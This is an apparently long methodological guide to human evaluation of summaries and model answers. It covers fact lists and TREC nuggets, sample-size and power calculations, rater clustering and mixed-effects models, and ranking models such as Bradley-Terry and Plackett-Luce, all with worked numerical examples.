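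The researchers wrote the units themselves. For each sentence of the reference summary, one unit gives the main point and each further unit adds a detail, with just enough context to make sense. "The council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge for six months" could become "The council voted to close the bridge", "The vote was on Tuesday" and "The closure will last six months". Writing the units took two to five minutes per summary and about 150 hours in total. Crowdworkers who had passed a test then marked which units appeared in each system's summary.

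The basic score, f, is the share of units that a summary contains. Because longer summaries can contain more units, Liu and colleagues also calculate an adjusted score:

adjusted score = f × e^min(0, (1 − s/r)/α)

Here s and r are the lengths of the system's summary and the reference summary in words, and a smaller α increases the penalty for length. Summaries no longer than the reference keep their full score. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, α is 2, so a summary 50% longer than the reference has its score multiplied by e^(−0.25), or 0.78. If it contains 60% of the units, its adjusted score is 47%.

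The researchers chose α separately for each collection to remove the correlation between score and length. The adjustment can change the ranking of summarizers. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and contained 44.5% of the units, while BRIO's averaged 70 words and contained 44.0%. After the adjustment, BRIO scored 37.2 and GSum 34.9. Researchers who adjust scores for length should also publish the unadjusted scores and the average lengths.

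Alpha was 0.75 when crowdworkers matched single units, but only 0.22 when workers from the same pool scored from 1 to 5 how well each summary covered the article's important information. Much of this improvement came from using the list, because raters no longer had to decide what was important, which is the hardest decision. High agreement on matching is therefore not evidence that the list contains the right facts.

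### Coverage scores without a list

Liu and colleagues also tested what influences raters who have no list. For 100 articles, crowdworkers scored summaries by 12 systems without seeing the article. In a separate task, they scored how well the summaries covered the article. The systems' average scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.93, so seeing the article made little difference to which systems did well.

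Both sets of scores also rose with length (correlations of 0.83 and 0.88). In a small follow-up with four raters, each rater's coverage scores correlated more strongly with the scores they gave without the article (0.40) than with other raters' coverage scores (0.19).

This suggests that raters' general taste influenced their coverage scores, but it doesn't prove that they ignored the article. Longer summaries usually contain more information, and raters can see this without reading the source. The coverage scores had almost no correlation with the adjusted unit scores (−0.09), partly because the adjustment removes the effect of length.

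The results for GPT-3 are also ambiguous. In a comparison of four systems, raters gave it the highest scores on both tasks, but its summaries contained the fewest units, 27% compared with 43% for BRIO's. However, BRIO, unlike GPT-3, had learned from reference summaries like those that supplied the units. Raters liked the reference summaries least, giving them 2.94 out of 5 for coverage compared with GPT-3's 3.76. The unit scores show that GPT-3 chose different facts than the human writers did, but those facts may have been just as important.

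### Highlights instead of a list

Hardy and colleagues used their crowdworkers' highlights to show raters what mattered in each article. Three raters saw each article with its highlights, which were darker where more people had marked the same words. They then scored the summary from 1 to 100 on coverage (whether it included all the important information) and relevance (whether it included only important information). This method takes less work because nobody has to write or match facts, and researchers can reuse the highlights for new systems.

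The two systems in the study differed by 5.5 points on coverage with highlights and by 1.8 without them. A wider gap is not necessarily more accurate, and raters agreed only slightly more with highlights. The standard deviation between raters, as a share of the average score, fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for one system and from 0.90 to 0.86 for the other. Average scores were also higher with highlights, which lowers this measure even if raters differ by as many points as before. Highlights are a reasonable aid when there is no time to write lists, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for lists.

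### Long answers and reports

Lists are especially useful for long texts, because few raters can remember everything a report should contain. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has used them since 2003 to judge answers to open questions. TREC calls the facts "nuggets". Assessors label a nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

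In TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems searched a collection of web pages and wrote answers of up to 400 words. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues report in *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) that assessors needed about 2.5 hours per question to write a list of facts from the relevant pages, or about an hour to edit a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The finished lists averaged 14 facts. The main score was the share of vital facts that an answer fully stated.

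The 2025 track used longer requests, such as one about how sport affects society that mentioned athletes' pay, inclusion and business. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a second score for these requests, the share of subtopics on which an answer fully states at least one listed fact. Assessors matched the facts by hand for 20 entries on 22 requests. The best entry covered 70% of the subtopics but only 39% of the vital facts, so either score alone would be misleading.

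When GPT-4.1 matched the same lists in place of the assessors, all 20 entries scored higher on vital facts, and the best entry's score rose from 39% to 48%. But in 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only if the same people or the same model did the matching.

Similar lists are used to judge research reports. *Autorubric* (2026) describes ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 items that experienced researchers expect in the answers. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a report's score is the weight it earns divided by the total. Model judges disagreed on 14% to 15% of items about listing things or giving depth, but on 28% of items about critical analysis. A list is better suited to checking whether information is present than to judging whether the reasoning is good. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which derives its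 lists from several expert reports, keeps completeness separate from the validity of the arguments because its general rules for judging arguments still need testing.

### Measuring relevance with the same list

The list can also be used to measure relevance, the share of an output's facts that are on the list. *Conversational Gold* (2025) calculates it by extracting the facts from an answer and counting how many match. If the summary of the bridge article also said that the bridge opened in 1931, four of its five facts would be on the list, for a relevance of 80%. It makes sense to count only vital facts for coverage but all listed facts for relevance, so that an output isn't penalized for either including or omitting useful background.

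Extracting every fact from every output is a lot of work. Lin and Demner-Fushman report that assessors in an early TREC pilot found it impossible, so TREC used length instead. Each listed fact in an answer added 100 characters, not counting spaces, to the answer's length allowance. An answer within its allowance got full marks for relevance, and a longer one was scored as its allowance divided by its length. For example, an answer with four listed facts in 500 characters scored 400/500, or 80%.

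TREC then combined relevance (P) and coverage (R) into one score, which in 2004 and 2005 was:

F = 10PR / (9P + R)

This formula strongly favours coverage. If coverage is 50%, halving relevance from 80% to 40% lowers F only from 0.52 to 0.49.

### Who writes the list

Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine more people label the facts on TREC's lists from 2003 to 2005 as vital or okay. System rankings based on one person's labels correlated with the official rankings at 0.84 to 0.93. The broad order was stable, but systems with similar scores could change places.

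One person's labels caused more problems on individual questions. For a question about the F-16 fighter plane, the only fact labeled vital was that the first F-16s were built in 1974, so any answer without it scored zero. The median score was zero on 41 of the 64 questions in 2004. Weighting each fact by how many people called it vital reduced that number to 23 once at least seven people had voted. Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend using about five people. Dang and Lin found that this voting also made the 2006 evaluation more stable, with little extra work.

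Voting is quick because people see only the question and the list, but they can't add a fact that the original assessor missed. A model's draft may also influence which facts people include. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic rankings with rankings based on human lists. The correlation was 0.83 on 20 questions where assessors had edited GPT-4o's drafts and 0.73 on 20 questions where they had written the lists from scratch. The researchers suggest that the drafts anchored the assessors, though the two sets of questions were different.

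It is safer to have people write their own list of facts before they see a draft, and before anyone sees the systems' outputs. The writers should know what the intended readers need and have no stake in any of the systems.

### Facts of unequal size

Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. If a list includes "The bridge will close for six months from April", a summary that omits the month may get no credit when the sentence counts as one fact, but half credit when it counts as two. Every system is scored against the same list, but the way the list's writers split the facts can still favour a system that gives many details about one topic.

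A list can also contain duplicates, so one statement in an answer could count twice. TREC's list for AARP, an American organisation for older people, had separate entries for "Receives millions for product endorsements" and "Receives millions from product endorsements".

*QAPyramid* (2024) proposes replacing units with question-answer pairs, such as "When will the closure start?" and "April". Assessors in another TREC track also write such pairs, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026). Questions make it clearer what raters should look for, but someone still has to decide which details to ask about.

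Exactly how the facts are split may matter little for ranking systems. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) found that in automatic scoring, plain sentences worked about as well as content units for comparing systems. Content units were most useful for scoring individual summaries, especially short ones. Researchers can test their own lists by having a second person write lists for about ten inputs and checking whether the systems' scores change much.

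### Good content that nobody listed

When a summary includes an important fact that is missing from the list, it gets no credit for coverage and its relevance score falls. Important facts are most likely to be missing when the list comes from a single summary. In an example from Hardy and colleagues, two systems' summaries of an article about a weather warning in Scotland included details that crowdworkers had highlighted as important but that the reference summary left out.

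To find facts missing from the list, a reviewer who doesn't know which system wrote each output can check the statements that matched no listed fact. If the source supports a statement and it is as important as the facts already listed, the reviewer should add it, and raters should then check every system's output for it. Longer outputs will supply more candidates, so the reviewer should judge importance by the source and the readers' needs, not by how often a statement appears in the outputs.

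Readers' preferences can also point to facts missing from the list. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared list scores with people's votes between answers from search-based chatbots, and found that people tended to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The exceptions are worth reading because, when people repeatedly choose the answer with fewer listed facts, they may prefer its style, or it may contain something useful that the list's writers overlooked.

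## How many documents, raters and judgements

The number of judgements a study needs depends mainly on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter on planning studies, recommends choosing that difference first. For example, a newspaper might replace its summarizer if readers preferred a new one 60% of the time, but might keep the old one if the figure were 53%, a lead of only six votes per hundred.

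### A formula for independent judgements

Suppose raters choose between systems A and B, and each judgement is independent of the others. By convention, researchers use a 5% test, which finds a difference only 5% of the time when the systems are equally good. They also aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference they care about. If A's true win rate is p, they need about this many judgements:

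n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The value 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and sets the test at the 5% level. It multiplies 0.5, the standard deviation of a single vote if the systems are equal. The value 0.84, from the same distribution, gives 80% power and multiplies √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation if A's win rate is p. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
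|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 54% | about 1,220 | about 1,640 |
| 53% | about 2,180 | about 2,910 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether model judges favour their own answers, arrived at almost the same number, 114 observations for a win rate of 65% and 90% power. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* uses a simpler formula, which at 80% power is 1.96/(p − 0.5)². Halving the difference between the win rate p and 0.5 therefore quadruples the number of judgements needed.

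The formula's 194 judgements exclude ties, so if 20% of votes are ties, researchers need to collect 243. Comparing more systems also raises the number. Four systems form six pairs, and a common way to limit false positives is to divide the 5% significance threshold by six. Detecting a 60% win rate then takes about 300 judgements per pair.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* suggests estimating the difference between systems from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In its example, system A wins 56% of 50 judgements, so the full study needs about 731 for 90% power. However, a win rate from 50 judgements has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true value could easily be 50% or 65%. A pilot this small can show that a difference is probably large, but it can't reliably show whether the full study needs 300 judgements or 3,000. It is better to base the sample size on the smallest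 difference worth detecting, which doesn't depend on chance results in the pilot.

### Studies that are too small

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the power of typical human evaluations by simulation. Simulation works for almost any design. Researchers assume a true difference between the systems and an amount of variation between raters and between texts. They then simulate thousands of studies of the planned size and run the planned test on each. The power is the share of these studies that find a significant difference in the right direction.

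Card and colleagues looked at rating-scale evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. Papers seldom reported how much raters varied, so the researchers estimated this from several large public datasets. With the high variation typical of most of these datasets, the common design had enough power only if the systems differed by at least 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Even with low variation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points would have taken ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items.

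Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer system B, but the researchers ask only 25 people, which gives the study about 30% power. B needs at least 18 of the 25 votes, or 72%, for a significant win, so every significant result in its favour overstates its lead. Occasionally the less preferred system wins by a significant margin. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones.

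Low power is probably a bigger problem now than in 2019. As Gehrmann and colleagues point out, the outputs of good systems differ less often and in subtler ways, so telling the systems apart takes more judgements.

### Whether 50 articles are enough

Shaib and colleagues conclude that 50 inputs are enough to find out which of two summarizers people prefer. This is consistent with the formula when the difference is large. Fifty independent judgements have about 80% power to detect a win rate of 70%, and detecting GPT-4's 79% win rate against StableLM would take only about 21.

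The claim cannot hold for StableLM and FlanT5, where StableLM won 54% of the time. If that is the true win rate, 50 independent judgements have less than a 10% chance of detecting the preference, and StableLM would get fewer than half of the votes in about 24% of such studies. Even 150 fully independent judgements, three for each article, would have only about a 16% chance of detecting it.

Shaib and colleagues based their conclusion on random sets of 50 articles drawn from the 100 they had already used. This shows whether 50 articles give the same winner as those 100, but not whether the 100 give the same winner as news articles in general. They may not, because the win rate of 54% is close to even. StableLM also stayed ahead in all 1,000 sets, which is puzzling. If it won on 54 of the 100 articles, it should have fallen behind in 16% to 24% of the sets, depending on whether a set could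 include the same article twice.

### Why judgements are not independent

The formula assumes that every judgement provides new information. In practice, one rater judges many texts, and several raters often judge the same text. Someone who likes short summaries will tend to choose the system with shorter output on every article, so their twentieth vote adds less than a first vote from someone else. If system A summarizes one article incorrectly, all three raters of that article may vote for B because of the same mistake.

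A standard correction for such clusters is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements in each cluster, such as all those from one rater, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used this correction to plan a human check of 480 items, because the items concerned only ten medical questions.

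Suppose the correlation ρ between judgements by the same rater is 0.1. If 60 raters make five judgements each, the design effect is 1.4, and the 300 judgements are equivalent to about 214 independent ones. If three raters make 100 each, the design effect is 10.9, and the 300 judgements are equivalent to about 28. Having the three raters judge more articles would hardly help, since at this correlation their judgements can never be equivalent to more than 30 independent ones.

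Clustering matters less on public comparison sites. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference for Chatbot Arena, where prompts rarely repeat. The paper did not test for correlation between votes by the same visitor.

### False positives with few raters

Steen and Markert studied how often researchers overlook this problem and how much harm it does. They examined papers on new summarization systems published at major language-processing venues from 2017 to 2019. Of the 105 papers, 58 included new human evaluations, with 95 studies in total. Only 26 of these studies fully described how raters and summaries were matched, including six of the 49 that used crowdworkers. Without that description, a study might report 100 summaries with three judgements each, which could mean three raters or 300.

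About half of the 95 studies had no statistical test. Most of the others used a t-test or analysis of variance, which assume independent judgements. None of the papers used a method that allowed for differences between raters.

In their own experiments on coherence and repetition, Steen and Markert compared summaries by four systems and one person. They divided the 100 articles into 20 blocks of five and assigned three raters to each block. Nobody judged more than one block, so each task had 60 raters and 1,500 judgements.

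BART had the highest average for coherence, 5.25 out of 7, ahead of the human summaries at 4.33. The human summaries had the best average for repetition (6.14), but several systems scored close to them and were not significantly different. Raters needed less time with rankings than with ratings to reach an equally dependable result on coherence, but more time on repetition.

Steen and Markert then used the ratings to simulate studies in which all systems were equally good, so any significant difference between systems was a false positive. The simulated raters and articles varied as much as the real ones. Each study had 100 articles and three judgements per summary, and only the number of raters changed, from 3 to 300.

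With three raters judging everything, ordinary tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, compared with the nominal 5%. The tests treated the 100 articles as independent evidence, although the scores mostly reflected the tastes of the same three people. With 60 raters, as in the real experiments, the rate was about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each rater judged only one article and the researchers averaged the scores for each article.

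These results are false positives only if the claim is about raters in general. If three editors will be the only users of a summarizer, only their preferences matter, and a test that accounts only for differences between articles is reasonable. The conclusion should then be that these three editors prefer system A, not that readers in general do.

### Mixed-effects models

One solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between systems while allowing for variation between raters and between documents. For pairwise comparisons, a simple version is:

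logit P(A beats B) = β + u_r + v_d

The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 50%. β is the general preference for A, u_r is how much more rater r favours A than a typical rater does, and v_d is how much better A does on document d than on a typical document. If β is 0.4, a typical rater has a 60% chance of choosing A on a typical document. A rater whose u_r is −0.8 has a 40% chance of choosing A on the same document.

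In the model, u_r and v_d come from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and fitting the model estimates how widely they vary. If raters differ a lot, the estimate of β becomes less certain, because other raters might have had different preferences. The researchers then test whether β could plausibly be zero.

Steen and Markert's version is for ratings:

logit P(Y ≤ c) = μ_c − (β_s + u_r + u_rs + v_d + v_ds)

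Y is the rating, c is a point on the scale, μ_c is the threshold for that point, and β_s is the quality of system s. Now u_r stands for how generous the rater is, and u_rs for how much the rater likes system s. The corresponding terms for documents are v_d and v_ds. The pairwise version has no term for generosity because a rater's generosity affects both outputs equally.

Besides u_r and v_d, the ratings model needs u_rs and v_ds, which statisticians call random slopes, to prevent one rater's taste from counting as a real difference between systems. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, explains that leaving out slopes that vary leads to more false positives. But including every possible slope can reduce power, and the software may fail to find a solution if there is too little data. Steen and Markert included them all, which is the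 safer choice when a false claim would be worse than a missed difference.

### Averaging within blocks

A simpler solution is to combine the judgements into independent averages. In Steen and Markert's design, no two blocks share a rater or an article. Researchers can therefore average each system's scores within each block and compare the systems across the 20 blocks with an ordinary test.

Suppose A's average lead over B is 0.3 points, and its lead varies across the 20 blocks with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6/√20, or 0.13, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58. A is probably better, but its lead could be tiny. Treating all 300 scores for each system as independent would have made the result look much more certain.

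Steen and Markert found that this method had about as much power as a mixed-effects model when there were enough blocks, but less when there were few. Researchers have to plan for it before collecting data, because if crowdworkers can judge as many summaries as they like, the same person may appear in every block, and the averages are then no longer independent.

### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, several raters judge the same documents, while in a nested design each rater judges different documents. In both designs, a rater who judges a document should judge every system's output for it. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found strong evidence for this in translation. For English to German, giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the chance that a repeat study would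 confirm every significant difference between systems.

Many researchers collect three judgements per summary because this gives a better score for each summary. To rank systems, though, it is better to spend the same judgements on more documents. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that a nested design always has more power than a crossed one with the same raters and the same number of responses per rater. The reason is visible in the approximate variance of a win rate:

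variance = σ²_r/R + σ²_d/D + σ²_e/N

R is the number of raters, D the number of documents and N the number of judgements. The three σ² terms are the variances due to raters' preferences, documents and everything else. Nesting increases D while R and N stay the same.

The formula also shows that many raters cannot make up for few documents, or the reverse. With only 20 documents, the second term remains no matter how many raters join the study. Judd and colleagues note that power can then level off well below 100%.

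### Spending 300 judgements

Suppose researchers can afford 300 pairwise judgements of news summaries. In this invented example, raters account for 10% of the variation between votes, articles for 20% and everything else for 70%. The last column shows the smallest win rate each design could detect with about 80% power.

| Design | Raters | Articles | Standard error | Detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
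| Three raters judge everything | 3 | 100 | 9.7 points | 77% |
| Crossed: five articles per rater, three raters per article | 60 | 100 | 3.9 points | 61% |
| Nested: five articles per rater, one rater per article | 60 | 300 | 3.4 points | 60% |
| Four articles of their own per rater, one shared | 60 | 260 | 3.5 points | 60% |

Using 60 raters instead of 3 brings the largest improvement. The 77% is still optimistic because three people are too few to show how much raters vary. Nesting brings a smaller gain, and the crossed design would need about 386 judgements to match the nested one. The gain from nesting would be even smaller if articles affected the votes less.

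Evidence from real data also supports nesting. When Steen and Markert drew small samples from their own judgements, nested samples matched the full results at least as well as crossed ones, and usually better. In their simulations, nesting always increased power, especially when there were few judgements.

Riley and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in German and Chinese translations of 181 documents. For both languages, rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) also found that 900 ratings of translated passages gave more accurate system scores when they covered more documents. Both studies used trained professionals, so the advantage might be different with crowdworkers, who tend to vary more.

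A nested design costs the same as a crossed one only if extra documents are cheap. Adding 200 news articles and their summaries costs little, but a crossed design may be better value if someone has to write a list of important facts for each article.

### Why some overlap is still needed

A fully nested study cannot measure agreement, because no two raters judge the same text. If one rater always prefers B, the researchers can't tell whether that person was careless, had unusual taste or happened to get articles on which B did well.

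The last design in the table deals with this by having each rater judge four articles alone and a fifth that two other raters also judge. It uses the same 300 judgements to cover 240 unshared articles and 20 shared ones, and the standard error rises only from 3.4 to 3.5 points. An alpha based on 20 articles is imprecise, but it would reveal a serious problem with the instructions. If the three raters who share each article form a block, the researchers can still average within 20 independent blocks.

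Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all raters the same amount of work. Equal workloads made rankings more stable for German, but for Chinese, very unequal workloads did. They suspect this is because the Chinese raters disagreed too much about individual documents, and recommend clearer guidelines and training.

### When more raters per text are worthwhile

Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their simulations don't show that extra raters are the best use of a fixed budget. Going from 3 to 10 raters for each of 100 items raises the total from 300 to 1,000 ratings, so the simulations show only that a larger study has more power. The recommendation therefore need not contradict the case for nesting.

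Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, kept the total number of ratings fixed and sometimes found an advantage in collecting as many as 100 per item. They simulated models that predict how people rate things such as toxic comments. Many ratings per comment helped when the score depended on how close a model came to people's average rating or to the spread of their ratings. When they simply counted the comments on which one model came closer than the other, more comments with fewer ratings each worked better. A preference study is more like the second case, because it counts wins and doesn't need a precise score for each text.

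Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated this kind of analysis with real ratings and accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of 20 comments. The number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and from 500 to 1,000 on others. These increases are approximate because the researchers tried only a few totals. The best number of ratings per item was less consistent. For win counts, it was 4 for toxic comments but 100 for judging whether conversations were safe.

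It is clearly worth having several raters per text when the verdict on each text matters, such as when checking whether a medical summary is safe to publish. It also helps when researchers want to know how opinions about a text are divided.

### Planning a study of many systems

When a study compares many systems, researchers may care more about the full ranking than about any one pair. They can simulate the planned study and count how often it recovers the assumed ranking. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this for 24 systems, with 30 comparisons per participant. The simulated study recovered the ranking 87% of the time with 60 participants and 92% with 80. The researchers wanted at least 90%, so they set 80 as the minimum and aimed for about 100. The result depends on the assumed gaps between systems, so the simulation is worth repeating with smaller gaps before hiring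 raters.

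## Turning choices into a ranking

Researchers need a rule for turning judgements into a ranking, and different rules can put different systems first. Suppose 100 raters each read three summaries of an article, one each from systems A, B and C, and rank them from best to worst. Each rater has a different article, so the judgements are independent.

| Ranking, best to worst | Judgements |
|---|---|
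| A, B, C | 28 |
| A, C, B | 17 |
| B, A, C | 22 |
| B, C, A | 13 |
| C, A, B | 8 |
| C, B, A | 12 |

### Counting choices and wins

The simplest score for a system is the number of times it came first. Researchers who use best-worst scaling usually subtract the number of times it came last. They can also split each ranking of three systems into three pairwise results and average each system's win rates against the other two.

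| System | First choices | Last choices | Best minus worst | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 25 | +20 | 60% |
| B | 35 | 25 | +10 | 55% |
| C | 20 | 50 | −30 | 35% |

With three systems, the last two columns always give the same order, because ranking first means two wins, ranking second means one, and ranking last means none.

A leads on every score, but only 53 of the 100 raters put A above B. The 95% confidence interval for that win rate runs from about 43% to 63%, so it is quite possible that most readers prefer B. A's score of +20 is twice B's +10, but the interval for that 10-point lead runs from about −17 to +37. C loses to A by 33 to 67 and to B by 37 to 63. The data are good evidence that readers like C least, but they don't show whether A or B is best.

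### The Bradley-Terry model

An average win rate is misleading if some systems faced weaker opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each system a strength, θ, and predicts every comparison from the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

LMSYS added its terms for length and formatting to this model. Only differences between strengths matter, so researchers usually set the average strength to zero.

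Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If every pair has been compared equally often, these are the strengths at which each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With all three strengths at zero, the model predicts 100 wins for each system. A actually won 120 of its 200 comparisons, B won 110 and C won 70, so A's and B's strengths have to rise and C's has to fall. Predicted and actual wins match when the strengths are about +0.28 for A, +0.14 for B and −0.41 for C. The fitted model gives A a 53% chance of beating B and a 67% chance of beating C, and B a 63% chance of beating C, almost exactly as in the data.

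Public rankings often convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying them by 174, which would put A 24 points ahead of B. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in that lead by drawing 100 rankings at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, refitting the model, and doing this many times. Before conversion, A's lead is 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.19, so the true lead could easily be zero. If each rater judged several articles, researchers should resample raters, keeping each rater's judgments together, or use a mixed-effects model.

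When three systems have all been compared equally often, the model adds little to a table of wins. It is much more useful when many systems have been compared unevenly, because it can estimate the result of a comparison that never took place by multiplying the odds along a chain of other comparisons. For example, A beat B by 53 to 47 and B beat C by 63 to 37, so the estimated odds of A beating C are 1.13 × 1.70, or 1.92. That is a win rate of 66%, compared with an actual rate of 67%.

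If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strength scores can reproduce the results. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing such data into a single order can give unstable or distorted rankings. Comparing the win rates predicted from the scores with the observed ones would reveal the problem.

### Choices among three or more outputs

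The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best output, then of the best of the rest:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B + e^θ_C) × e^θ_B / (e^θ_B + e^θ_C)

Fitted to the 100 rankings, it gives strengths of about +0.26, +0.14 and −0.40, close to those from Bradley-Terry. It predicts that 41%, 37% and 22% of raters will rank A, B and C first, while the actual shares were 45%, 35% and 20%. Differences of that size are likely to occur by chance in 100 judgements. If raters picked only the best output, researchers can use just the first fraction in the formula.

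Both models assume that the odds of choosing one system over another don't depend on which other systems are in the study. The assumption is named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. If A gets 45 first choices and B gets 35, adding a fourth system should take votes from both in proportion, so the ratio stays at 45 to 35.

### Near copies and split votes

Suppose the developers of A enter a second version, D, which writes almost the same summaries. The 45 raters who chose A split between A and D more or less at random, and nobody else changes their choice.

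| System | Predicted first choices | Actual first choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 23 |
| D, the near copy of A | 31 | 22 |
| B | 24 | 35 |
| C | 14 | 20 |

B now leads, even though 53 of the 100 raters still prefer A to B. The prediction fails because D takes all its votes from A. A study should therefore include just one version of each system if it counts only first choices, or else collect pairwise comparisons or full rankings.

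Near copies can also distort average win rates, in the opposite direction. Suppose the fourth system is instead a slightly worse copy of B. It does as well as B against A and C, but loses to B in 80 of 100 comparisons. B's average win rate rises to 63%, while A's is 58%. Bradley-Terry also puts B first, although A still beats B by 53 to 47. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Bradley-Terry behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each position in a ranking, and such rules are sensitive to near duplicates. A company could exploit this by entering weak variants of its own model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) similarly notes how easily related versions can crowd a leaderboard. With only a few systems, the best protection is to publish the result for every pair.

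Related models do break the assumption in real votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct comparisons, excluding ties, but the two models' results against other opponents implied only 60.3%. Across model families, votes between two versions of one model were as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict for a gap in strength 1.37 times as large (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), so a predicted win rate of 70% would be 76% in practice. This is probably because near copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

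Correcting for this barely changed Arena's ranking, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. It matters more to a developer checking whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the new version's win rate over the old one to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many there were, whereas more direct votes would keep reducing the error.

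Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot show whether near copies split first choices. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges. When they added a near copy to a choice between two answers, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. The effect was small, though, and the average effect was not clear when they compared choices within the same prompt. In an older collection of ratings by 1,396 people, they found a clear effect for only one pair of models. The example with A and D, in which raters cannot tell the copies apart, is therefore an extreme case.

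### Counting ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties, so researchers usually either leave them out or count each one as half a win for both systems. Suppose 60 of the 100 raters had seen no difference between A and B, 23 had preferred A and 17 had preferred B. A's win rate would be 53% with ties counted as half wins and 57.5% with ties left out.

The 57.5% covers only the raters who had a preference, while the 53% also includes those who did not, counting each tie as half a win. Neither is stronger evidence than the other that A is better, because both depend on the same 40 votes. The margin of error is about 15 points for the first and about 6 for the second, so neither is significantly above 50%. The raw counts (23 wins for A, 17 for B and 60 ties) are clearer than either percentage.

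For a larger set of systems, researchers can use a version of the model that predicts ties. In Davidson's version, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes it, with w for e^θ, the chance of a tie is:

P(tie) = ν√(w_A w_B) / (w_A + w_B + ν√(w_A w_B))

The parameter ν measures how readily raters call a tie. Here it would be about 3, which gives two equal systems a 60% chance of tying. The Rao-Kupper model instead assumes that raters call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Under both models, ties are most likely between systems of similar strength.

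How a ranking handles ties matters most when ties are common. In Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, people who had talked to two chatbots side by side declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Many of their conversations probably raised no question of safety. If those ties had been left out, the safety ranking would have been based on about a third of the judgements.

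Recomputing the ranking with a different rule for handling ties is a useful check. *ORAV* (2026), a comparison of systems that generate video with sound, found the same order with the Davidson model, the Rao-Kupper model and ties counted as half wins. If the order changes, the systems are probably too close to rank.

### What majority voting discards

When several raters judge the same article, researchers often record it as a win for whichever system most of them preferred, as Goyal and colleagues did. A three-to-two vote then counts the same as a five-to-zero vote.

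Suppose the 100 judgements had covered only 20 articles, with five raters each, and A still had 53 votes to B's 47. If A's votes are spread out at about three per article, A can win the majority on 17 articles. If they are concentrated on articles where all five raters prefer A, it may win only 5. The vote totals are the same, but counting majorities makes A look far better than B in the first case and far worse in the second.

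Majority voting also exaggerates small, consistent preferences. If every rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring A, a majority of five will prefer A on 68% of articles. Readers may mistake that 68% for the share of people who prefer A.

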